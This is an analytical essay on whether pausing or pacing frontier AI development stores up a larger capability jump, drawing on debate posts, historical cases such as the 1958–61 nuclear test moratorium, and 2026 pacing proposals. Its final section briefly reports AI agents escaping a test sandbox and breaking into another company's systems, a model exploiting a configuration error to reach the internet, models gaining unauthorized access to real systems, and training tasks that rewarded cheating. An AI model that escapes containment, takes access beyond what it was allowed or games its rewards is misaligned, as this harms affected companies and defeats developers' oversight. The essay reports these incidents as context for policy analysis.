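In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the idea of an overhang to argue for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as AI that is generally smarter than people, and calls for a gradual transition in which society gains experience with each stronger system. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest path combined an early AGI with a slow takeoff, meaning a slow rise from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He argued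 that starting early made a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang."

The reasoning resembles Shulman and Sandberg's. If AGI arrives while chips are still scarce, its makers can't suddenly run many more copies or train a much larger successor. If it arrives ten years later, chips will be cheaper and more plentiful.

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz set out the strongest version of the case for speed they could find, without fully accepting it. They agree that a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have longer to prepare. The case for speed depends on an early AGI making a slow takeoff more likely, and on a month during the takeoff being worth more than a month before it, since researchers would then have powerful systems to study and governments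 would have clearer reasons to act. If moving early loses six months before the takeoff and adds three months during it, each added month must be worth more than twice as much as each lost month.

Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), reconstructs a different version that concerns methods rather than chips. An AI somewhat smarter than people could find easy improvements that they had missed and quickly make itself far more capable on the same hardware. If people find those improvements first, further progress will require more chips, which are expensive, slow to obtain and hard to buy in secret.

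Alexander doubts that using up time now would gain time later, because that would require companies that raced early to become careful when the stakes rise, and governments to respond well. Alignment researchers had told him that existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle. He also points out that a company seeking a gradual transition could wait to release each model until society had adapted to the last one and researchers had learned what they could from it, but OpenAI was releasing models much faster.

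Altman's own plans created another difficulty for the argument. A year after making it, he was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chips and other AI infrastructure, which would have increased the compute available for a fast takeoff. Even if developers put chips to use as soon as they are made, they can later move them from serving customers or running experiments to a large training run, or use them to run copies of a new AI. This weakens one possible defense of his plans, which is that immediate use is safest because capability then rises steadily and no idle stock builds up.

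OpenAI's growth since 2023 counts against the hardware version of the argument. Its installed compute rose 17-fold in two years. If price-performance improves 1.3x a year, a developer with a fixed budget would wait almost eleven years for the same increase. Progress in AI brought in the revenue and investment that paid for those chips, so moving early made chips plentiful sooner. By the measure used above, OpenAI had about as much room for a larger run at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023, when the ratio was 13x.

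## Does a pause make the next jump larger?

A pause makes a larger jump possible if chips, money and better methods accumulate while it lasts. Developers would take that jump only if the pause ended suddenly and they skipped the models in between. Lifting a limit on compute per training run would allow a smaller jump than lifting a limit on capability, because developers can keep applying better methods under a compute limit.

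### The argument

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, AI researcher Nora Belrose makes the overhang argument that if governments lifted a pause all at once, developers could immediately use chips improved in the meantime to train much stronger models. She wrote it for a 2023 online debate, hosted by the Center for Effective Altruism, among people who all thought AI dangerous. She observes that most proposals would restrict training but not hardware research, since the same chips go into consumer electronics and scientific computing. The computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips, the main hardware for AI, doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, AI systems would run at least 16 times as fast after ten years and 256 times as fast after twenty.

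*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, gives the same objection to a six-month pause. Research on methods might slow slightly, but hardware would improve as before. When the pause ended, every company would rush to use the progress it had missed, and capability would rise in "one giant jump".

At Belrose's rate, six months of cheaper chips would let a dollar buy only about 15% more computing power. If methods also improved at 3x a year, effective computing power per dollar would roughly double over the six months. Alexander reports that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case the pause would change nothing.

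For a longer pause to produce a much larger jump, four things have to be true:

1. Chips, money and methods keep accumulating during the pause.
2. Developers can turn them into capability soon afterwards.
3. The restriction ends abruptly.
4. Developers then use the whole stock in one step, without training and studying models in between.

Belrose argues mainly for the first and third.

### Do chips and methods keep accumulating?

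A writer who posts as RobertM disputes that a pause would make the next jump larger in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, drafted in August 2023. He argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that raises capability. AI companies would need fewer chips, so chip makers would spend less on new designs and factories. AI companies would also invest less in research and in software for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. He would be less surprised by a spike in capability after a pause that held back only one of these inputs.

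He offers the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence. Manufacturers had been cautious about expanding even in a boom, so he expects them to be more cautious still if their largest customers cut back. Commenters on the post instead attribute the shortage to the time it takes to build factories and to Nvidia having so little competition that it could profit from keeping supply short. If the commenters are right, unmet demand could keep the factories busy for a while after training stopped.

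Their main answer is that customers would still need chips. Companies would buy them to run existing models and perhaps to control robots, and Nvidia sold graphics cards for games long before it sold chips for AI. One commenter adds that chip makers' existing commitments would delay any cut in hardware research by a few years. He thinks a pause would discourage people from joining the field only if it had already lasted about five years and everyone expected it to continue.

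Customers account for more of the demand for compute now than in 2023. About half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025, and Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers $252 billion whether or not it uses their chips. Chips covered by contracts like these would keep arriving during a pause.

The number of chips a developer has after a pause can depend heavily on customer demand. Suppose a developer splits its chips equally between customers and research, and both uses normally double every year. Without a pause, it has eight times as many chips after three years. If a three-year pause freezes the research half while customer demand keeps doubling, it has 4.5 times as many. If customer demand grows at only 1.4x a year because the models have stopped improving, it has about 1.9 times as many.

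RobertM is therefore right that a pause would make the stock smaller, but the stock would still grow unless the pause lasted years and covered more than the largest training runs. Customer demand might hold up because existing models would keep getting more useful. Belrose notes that language models do better when they can try many ideas and check their own work, and that cheaper chips make this more affordable.

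### How quickly could a developer catch up?

In his essay for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes after a pause. In the first, progress restarts at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves capability permanently two years behind where it would have been. In the second, an underlying trend keeps rising during the pause, and the developer quickly returns to it. He thinks the truth is between the two but does not know where.

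His range can be written as a small extension of the earlier identity:

available step = G^(ct)

Here *G* is yearly growth as before, *t* is the length of the pause in years, and *c* is the share of the missed growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, that a developer can recover at once. If *c* is 0, the pause adds nothing to the next step. If *G* is 15x, a three-year pause allows a step of 58x when *c* is 0.5 and 3,375x when *c* is 1.

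The value of *c* also determines whether a company that pauses alone loses its lead. If it can return to the old trend, it soon recovers the lead, but if progress only restarts at the old rate, it never makes up the lost time. Alexander's summary lists both the overhang and the risk of China catching up as objections to an American pause. The two objections can't both apply at full strength, because anything that lets America leap forward after a pause also restores some of its lead.

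Stein-Perlman doubts that developers would fully catch up after a pause, mainly because each large training run teaches a developer how to do the next one. For example, engineers learn which faults in a bigger cluster interrupt training. A developer that skips the intermediate runs encounters all these problems during its most expensive run.

Stronger models also help developers build the next ones by bringing in revenue and investment, attracting researchers, producing data on how people use them, and speeding up some of the research. A developer that has paused gets none of these benefits from the models it would have trained. Stein-Perlman concedes that a frightening model could instead slow development by leading governments or companies to hold back.

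He also asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. If methods improve 3x a year, the 2018 model would have lacked four years of improvements. That would have cut its effective compute about 81-fold, even if its inexperienced developers had made no mistakes, so chips alone would not have been enough to match GPT-4.

RobertM adds that much of the work has to be done sequentially. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a developer with a large stock of chips still has to run them in order, and may need nearly as long as it would have without a pause. In his example, a developer would have gained one point of capability in each of ten periods without a pause. Critics of a pause expect the developer to gain nothing for nine periods and then all ten points in the last. He replies that it would probably gain fewer than ten, and that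 nobody knows whether the danger begins at ten points or at two.

A recent forecast suggests the opposite for very short delays. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to his group's model of AI progress. On those figures, the company would recover about 94% of the lost time.

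Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The model is a forecast, so nobody has observed this catch-up. It describes a brief halt to one activity while all other research continues, which is the case where RobertM would expect a rebound. The share recovered should fall as a pause gets longer and covers more kinds of work.

### The 32,000-fold jump

The largest figure in this debate comes from a comment on RobertM's post. The commenter imagines a three-year pause that caps only the largest training runs, and multiplies three gains:

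- Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics card. The 4090 was four times as good as the 3090 at running models, so three more generations give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64x.
- Methods have historically improved faster than hardware, so they give at least another 64x.
- Spending on the largest runs has grown about 3x a year. A cautious 2x a year gives 8x.

The product is 32,768x, which he calls a large discontinuous change by anyone's standard.

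The hardware figure is far too high. Nvidia has taken about two years to release each generation of these cards, so three generations would take about six years. One card's advantage at one task is also a poor guide to how much training a dollar buys. Price-performance improves only 2.3x in three years at the rate Belrose cites. The next table replaces the hardware and methods figures with measured rates and keeps the spending figure.

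| Source of growth over three years | Comment | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64x | 2.3x (doubling every 2.5 years) |
| Better methods | 64x | 27x (3x a year) |
| Spending | 8x | 8x (2x a year) |
| Total | about 32,800x | about 500x |

The total falls 66-fold, to about 500x, and the hardware correction alone lowers it 28-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods contribute 53% of the new total, spending 33% and hardware 13%. Methods are also the least certain part. If they improve 10x a year, the total rises to about 18,000x, and if they don't improve at all, it falls to 18x. If spending instead grows 3x a year, as the commenter says it had before, the total becomes about 1,700x.

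A 500x step would still be enormous, but the developer would be behind where it would have been without the pause. This is because training compute alone has been growing at a rate that gives 125x in three years, while cheaper chips and higher spending together give 18x in this case.

The comment also leaves out the progress developers could make during the pause it describes. If the rule limits only the compute in each run, they can still use every new method in runs of the permitted size. They would release a series of better models over the three years, and the best of these would already have the 27x gain from methods by the end. The jump when the cap ends would then be the remaining 18x. It could be somewhat larger, because a few methods, like the Transformer, help more in bigger runs.

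### How would a pause end?

Belrose expects the end of a pause to be badly managed. She assumes some countries would stay out of the pause and keep advancing, though more slowly than before. As they caught up, pressure would grow inside the pausing countries to lift the restriction quickly. By then, the debate over lifting it may have become partisan and have little connection to the state of safety research.

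Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end to a pause plausible but far from inevitable. A law might lapse on a fixed date, or a court might strike it down. A government might also change its mind after a rival's breakthrough, as the United States did about space after Sputnik. He advises lawmakers to plan from the start for what will replace a ceiling, such as safety tests for each large training run or a ceiling that rises gradually.

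A fixed limit can also become less effective over time. Authorities can detect a training run above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than one above 10^20, and as chips get cheaper, more groups can afford a run of any given size. This weakens a pause, but it means the stored compute is used gradually, often by groups other than the leading developers.

Under a permanent restriction that nobody can evade, the stock of chips makes no difference to training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. An extended pause has the same effect while it lasts, but the jump that would follow if it collapsed keeps growing.

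Belrose objects to gradual lifting too. Even under a phase-out, she writes, the hardware that developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause. She is right, but the individual steps can stay small. Suppose that the compute available for training grows by a factor *G* each year and that, after a pause of *t* years, regulators let the ceiling rise by a larger factor *R* each year. The ceiling then catches up with the available compute after

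t × ln G / (ln R − ln G) years.

After a one-year pause with *G* at 5x, a ceiling that rises 10x a year takes 2.3 years to catch up. During that time, a developer that trains a model every quarter would take steps of 1.8x, compared with 1.5x without the pause. If the ceiling rises 25x a year, catching up takes one year, with quarterly steps of 2.2x. If it rises only 5x a year, it never catches up, and progress stays a year behind.

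*We're not ready* describes a more cautious way to end a pause. Developers resume scaling only when they can see how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and they stop again before the risk exceeds that level. This could mean decades of "small scaleups followed by pauses". The approach directly limits the size of each jump, provided that the science is good enough to determine how far developers can safely go.

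Rivalry makes such patience difficult. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", in which the leaders wait until dangerous AI is close and then stop for almost as long as their lead lasts. If the West were two years ahead of China, it would pause for just under two years. Pausing this late gives safety researchers the most advanced models to work on, but the leaders then resume with a rival close behind them and a strong reason to hurry. A "regulatory pause" lasts until an agency is ready to vet each new model, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. Alexander notes that industries often stay heavily regulated permanently, which makes a sudden return to unrestricted training less likely.

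### Would developers use the whole stock at once?

A company in a hurry would still have good reasons to train smaller models first. After three years with roughly the same products, customers would be eager for anything better, and the company's engineers would be out of practice at training models above the old limit.

Training intermediate models would take little time. A developer facing the 18x gap could split it into two steps of 4.3x by training one model in between. If the final run takes 100 days on the full cluster, the intermediate run would take 23. Four intermediate models would split the whole 500x jump into steps of 3.5x and take 40 days in total. The first two would need less training compute than the last model before the pause, because they would benefit from three years of improvements in methods.

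Finding time to study the models would be harder, and training a model without studying it does not make the jump smaller. Five models in 140 days leaves an average of four weeks for each, and only a few days for the smallest. A developer that trained all five but studied only the last would still have made the full 500x jump.

Developers might also skip intermediate models if they expected the restriction to return, since it would make sense to train the largest model possible while they could. A company might do the same if it believed a rival was one model away from a decisive lead. Both situations are most likely when a pause collapses, so the premise that developers would skip models partly depends on the premise about abrupt endings.

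RobertM thinks developers would need a long time to use up the stock of unused compute even if they tried. People who worry about overhangs usually expect that, without a pause, the final approach to superhuman AI would take a couple of years. He argues that a pause would leave researchers less time with the strongest models only if developers then made the same progress in months, or a year at most, and he doubts that they could.

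### What different restrictions leave behind

The table applies the measured rates from the 32,000x example to four kinds of three-year restriction. The last column shows the largest step that would become possible when each restriction ended, assuming developers could use everything immediately.

| Restriction | What developers can still do | Possible step at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capability | Improve methods and buy chips, but train nothing stronger | 500x |
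| Cap on compute per training run | Use better methods in runs below the cap | 18x |
| Halt to all capability research | Serve customers with existing models | 18x or less |
| Limit on chip production | Train the largest model their chips allow | Little more than without the limit |

A ceiling on capability builds up the most potential for a later jump, because developers have to hold back every improvement in method as well as their chips. However, some of these untried methods would probably fail in a stronger model.

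A cap on training compute is a weaker pause because developers can still improve their methods. Belrose objects that companies would exploit it with models that have fewer parameters but use them more efficiently. However, progress of this kind during the cap makes the jump smaller when it ends. A commenter on RobertM's post warns that a new kind of network could be dangerous with far less compute, and suggests a limit more than 100 times lower for designs that clearly scale differently from present language models.

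Halting all capability research would remove the gain from better methods, leaving only the 18x from cheaper chips and higher spending. Even 18x is probably too high, because investors would have little reason to double their spending every year on a product that nobody is allowed to improve. The research teams would also have broken up or moved to other work. Another commenter agrees with RobertM about this case but considers it unrealistic. The only pause he expects anyone to achieve is a cap on the largest models, which he thinks would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. That estimate seems too high, because it includes methods that developers would already have put to use.

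A limit on chip production differs from a pause because developers never have to stop training. Stein-Perlman says the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive. Developers could still move chips from serving customers to training, as they can today, but the limit doesn't give them more chips to move. The limit is also slow to undo. A commenter who favors delaying new chip factories by five years points out that nobody can make up lost time on factories as fast as on software.

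### The pacing proposals of 2026

By 2026 the debate had shifted from pausing AI development to slowing it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He said this did not mean halting training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026), he wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

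On November 30 he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation. As quoted by Common Dreams, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons, none of which is the overhang argument: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

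In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi takes the first reason to be about America pausing without China. He asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

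The most detailed alternative comes from Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify each one by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Companies would then move chips from capability research to customers and safety work. In the proposal's example, the shares change like this:

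| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The developer keeps all its chips, so it could reverse the move quickly. Going back from 19% to 64% would give capability research 3.4 times as much compute at once. Larsen and Dean actually recommend a 15% cap from January 2027, and reversing that would give it 4.3 times as much. But models keep improving under the cap, so the developer would not have several years of unused methods to apply. It would also have to turn away customers to get most of the chips back, and rivals and regulators would see from the audits what it was doing.

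A limit on the share of compute slows progress once and then lets it pick up again. OpenAI's installed compute grew about 4.5x in 2025. After another year like that, 15% of its chips would do as much work as 64% did at the start. This roughly fits Larsen and Dean's estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider that delay too short and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

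An earlier proposal from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by adjusting limits on how companies use their compute. Companies would devote, for example, at least 70% to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. The government would measure capabilities and change these minimums as needed. Companies would also have to publish nearly all code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using it to get ahead.

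If the rule left only 5% of compute for capability research, a company that had previously used 64% could increase it 13-fold by returning to that share when the rule ended. Until such rules are ready, the group suggests a complete pause in which companies spend all their compute on running models. This would keep the chips in use and earning revenue, but the whole cluster would be available for a large training run on the day the pause ended.

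Amodei prefers thresholds to limits on compute. According to Diario TI, he wants a qualified agency to block models that reach certain capability levels until safety has improved to match, but he proposes no specific levels. The spacing of the thresholds would determine the size of each step. If they were close together, a developer would stop often and advance only a little each time. Chips and methods could accumulate during the stops if the thresholds were far apart, as they do under a ceiling on capability.

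He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. This slows *G* without stopping anyone from training at an intermediate scale, and it gives researchers time with each new model before it helps build its successor. Lifland's group estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay the same milestone by about two weeks. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a gap of perhaps nine months.

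The August proposal's preferred long-term rule is a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging whether companies meet it. One attraction is that companies might agree to use safer methods that are ten times less efficient. But if the agreement broke down, every company could apply a known tenfold efficiency improvement in its next training run.

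## What have past interruptions shown?

There is little historical evidence that technologies leap ahead after an outside force has held them back, but few technologies have been held back this way. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 with a burst of tests, including the largest bomb ever exploded. Battleships began to grow again after 1936 but stayed below their old trend. The interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short to build up much potential for a large jump, and OpenAI used most of the affected chips for other work.

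### What would count as evidence

If a pause stores up a larger jump, it should be followed by catch-up growth, which is progress faster than the earlier trend that closes some or all of the gap the pause created. Testing this requires a case in which something outside the technology stopped progress, the inputs kept improving, and the stop then ended.

An interruption is useful evidence here only if its cause came from outside, because many technologies stall on their own. Engineers meet a hard problem, solve it after some years, and then advance quickly. This looks like catch-up growth on a graph, but it isn't evidence of what happens when a law or a war holds back a technology that could have kept improving.

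### A search through other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger looked for such cases for AI Impacts in 2023. He used 21 case studies from an AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology, and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. He examined several hundred graphs in total, looking for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend, and looked up the causes when he found that pattern. He also checked technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

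These were the closest matches:

| Case | What happened | Why it is not a clear example |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Stalled in 1939, then rose quickly from 1963 to 1965 | Fell short of the old trend and soon stalled again |
| Optical cables | Paused, then returned to trend | The next generation needed three technical changes at once |
| Particle accelerators | Grew in three spurts between 1930 and 2010 | Each design ran out of room until a new one replaced it |
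| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933 | Good price data are missing, and people drank less afterwards than before |

Only the land speed record was interrupted by an outside cause and then grew faster afterwards. The Second World War halted record attempts in 1939, when the record was about 370 miles per hour. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and by late 1965 the record was about 600 miles per hour. Extending a straight line from the 1922 record of 134 miles per hour through the 1939 record gives about 730 by late 1965, so drivers recovered a little under two-thirds of the gains they had missed.

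Even this case is an imperfect match. The war ended in 1945, but the fast growth started 18 years later, when the crucial input, jet engines, came on the market. Setting speed records is also a small pursuit, in which the most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspects that someone would have used a jet engine sooner if more had been at stake.

He suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is so rare. Bans tend to last because the coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has probably lost money and influence. Bans that do end often leave stricter rules behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The following year, a conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines.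 Some of these were later relaxed, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

A ban also drives away money and people. Investors may come back quickly once it ends, but most students who chose another career won't. Like RobertM, Heninger expects inputs to improve more slowly when a ban removes a major customer. Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without them. But AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips. The one near match therefore had an advantage that AI would lack, at least if a pause cut demand for chips.

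Heninger adds that people don't expect an overhang in other industries. Nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of deregulation hope costs could fall tenfold, back to their earlier level, whereas a jump to the old trend line would cut them about a millionfold. A commenter replies that reactor designers already have better designs, but the industry would first have to rebuild its workforce and factories. He would expect slow growth at first and faster growth later.

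### Is AI different because it depends on compute?

A reader of the AI Impacts blog points out that many technologies may show no overhang because their main bottleneck is research on the technology itself. A ban stops that research, so little accumulates during the ban. In AI the bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause.

The land speed record supports this objection, because the engine was the bottleneck and improved during the gap. But cheaper chips alone would not produce a large jump, as the three-year example in the previous section showed.

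Another commenter argues that AI research has already shown the effect, because researchers have often used new hardware to break records with known algorithms. The best-known example is probably AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Its developers trained a type of network from the 1980s on gaming chips. AlexNet shows that hardware can improve faster than AI researchers put it to use. But no outside force had stopped progress beforehand, so we can't use this example to estimate how much faster developers would move after a pause.

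Heninger's search also covered several hundred graphs, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Only a handful involve an outside force that stopped a technology and later went away, and one of those technologies partly rebounded. That is enough evidence to doubt that a large rebound is the normal outcome, but too little to estimate its probability for AI. A commenter who expects an overhang in AI accepts that such pauses are extremely rare and argues from the mechanism rather than from past cases.

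### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

A pause in nuclear testing, which Heninger did not examine, comes closer to what critics of an AI pause fear. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Their weapons laboratories kept working on designs. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on September 1.

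By the usual counts, the two largest powers carried out this many tests each year:

| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 6 | 9 | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| United States | 18 | 18 | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |

The Soviet Union carried out 138 nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962. Averaged over 1959 to 1962, that is 34.5 a year, almost exactly the 1958 figure. That was enough to make up for the tests missed at the 1958 rate, but not for the missed growth. Soviet tests had been increasing about 1.8-fold a year, which would have meant about 340 in 1962 alone. That trend is probably too steep a baseline, because the Soviet Union and the United States both rushed to finish tests before the moratorium. The United States averaged 26.5 tests a year over the same four years, about a third of its 1958 total.

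The size of the largest Soviet bomb did exceed its trend. On October 30, 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, 17 times the yield of its largest test before the moratorium. Soviet yields had grown from 0.4 megatons in 1953 to about 3 in 1957, and at that rate they would have reached only about 20 megatons by 1961. The designers had worked on the bomb for only about four months, but they could draw on an abandoned project from the 1950s. They had also tested a 12.5-megaton bomb a week earlier, which split the 17-fold increase into two steps of about fourfold each, though they had little time to learn from the first.

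This record reflects politics as much as stored-up capability. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a demonstration, and the bomb, at about 27 tonnes, was too heavy to be a practical weapon. The United States had tested a 15-megaton bomb in 1954 and saw little military use for much bigger ones. No country has tested a larger bomb since 1961.

An AI pause could end the way the nuclear testing moratorium did. Rivals had agreed to the moratorium and kept their research staff together, and then the Soviet Union broke it off with almost no warning. The Soviet Union had prepared for this and gained the most at first. The United States resumed testing within two weeks, but only with small underground tests, and did not begin its main series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

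A long AI pause would probably weaken developers more than the nuclear testing moratorium weakened the weapons laboratories. A nuclear test checks a design that physicists have mostly worked out already, while an AI training run creates the model. Governments also paid the laboratories throughout the moratorium, but the size of an AI training run depends on a company's chips and money, and some of that money comes from earlier models.

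### Battleships between the wars

The limits on battleships lasted much longer. In February 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to stop building most new battleships for ten years and to keep later ones below 35,000 tons. A second treaty in 1930 extended the halt. Japan then withdrew, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Engines, gunnery and aircraft improved while the limits were in force.

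Battleships grew again after the Washington treaty, but they did not return to the old trend. The largest warships had grown from about 18,000 tons with Britain's *Dreadnought* in 1906 to about 42,000 with *Hood* in 1920. Growth at the same percentage rate would have led to a ship of about 150,000 tons by 1941, and growth by the same tonnage each year would have led to one of about 78,000. Japan's *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, was about 64,000 tons when it entered service that year. Its 18-inch guns were the same size as guns that Britain and Japan had both planned before the treaty.

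The treaties also reduced orders for armor plate, and British steelmakers lost so much capacity that Britain had to buy some of its armor from Czechoslovakia in the late 1930s. The drop in orders is an example of the fall in demand for inputs that Heninger describes.

A commenter on his study argues that aircraft carriers show the rebound better than battleships. Aircraft had been improving for years while navies built few ships. Counting a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, the commenter estimates that the US fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 carriers when the war began to 61.2 in 1945, an 8.4-fold increase. Another commenter answers that war caused the growth, since the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. This explanation is hard to rule out because the treaties ended only five years before the country entered the war.

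Heninger followed up the suggestion with data on the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. The US navy seemed to show an overhang, and perhaps the Italian navy did too, but the navies of the other great powers did not. He then decided not to trust the data, because they mix warships with support vessels and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thinks a navy's tonnage mostly reflects how threatened a country feels.

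A limit on the size of each ship is reasonably comparable to a cap on compute per training run. Navies improved whatever the rules still allowed. The United States and Japan turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the next war. AI developers could also improve their methods under a cap. But a battleship takes years to build, so navies could not use their accumulated improvements nearly as quickly as a developer with a working cluster could.

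Both arms agreements ended outright, unlike most of the regulation Heninger has in mind. A domestic rule has an agency and a political coalition to defend it, while an agreement between rivals lasts only as long as each side wants to keep it. A pause that depends on a treaty between the United States and China may therefore be more likely to collapse suddenly than one run by a single national regulator.

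### Chip controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, creating a natural experiment in how developers cope with scarce hardware. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, this difference should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The identity G^t gives a similar lead of about 12 months, the time effective compute takes to rise 16-fold when it grows 15x a year.

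Chinese models have trailed the leading US models by only about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Copying could explain most of why the gap is so small, though scarce compute may also have led Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs gain about 6.5 months from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also wait until training data becomes cheaper and other companies have shown which methods work.

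ChinaTalk doubts that a shortage of compute helps researchers find better methods, because well-supplied labs can run more experiments. It also notes that efficient Chinese methods spread to American labs. Anthropic's new defenses against distillation may provide a better test. The company says early evidence suggests they have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defenses hold and other companies match them, how far Chinese labs lag will show more clearly how much they achieve with their own methods.

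US chip export controls on China can't show what developers would do with a stock of idle chips, because the controls keep such a stock from forming. Chinese labs have kept training with the chips they could get. The United States has changed the controls several times but never removed them, so nobody has seen what would happen if they ended completely.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China overall, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If a Chinese lab could suddenly buy enough chips to close that gap, it could increase its training compute about 3.5x in one step. This would be a substantial jump for the lab, but it would only bring it level with leading American labs.

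### The interruptions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and used the time to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

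OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and restarted it on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began on July 20, when the company first shut down part of its training system, it lasted 39 days.

In September another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

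Anthropic's interruptions were narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that for about a month starting in April, the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and fixed those environments before using them again. The company also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after learning that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still on hold.

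The next table shows the most that each interruption could have added to a later step, assuming that every input kept growing and the developer could use all the growth at once. The last column converts the length of each interruption into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the rate of about 15 points a year seen since GPT-5.

| Interruption | Length | Added at 5x a year | Added at 15x a year | Added at 50x a year | Index points |
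|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 5% | 9% | 13% | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's summer pause | 14 days | 6% | 11% | 16% | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's April freeze | about 30 days | 14% | 25% | 38% | 1.2 |
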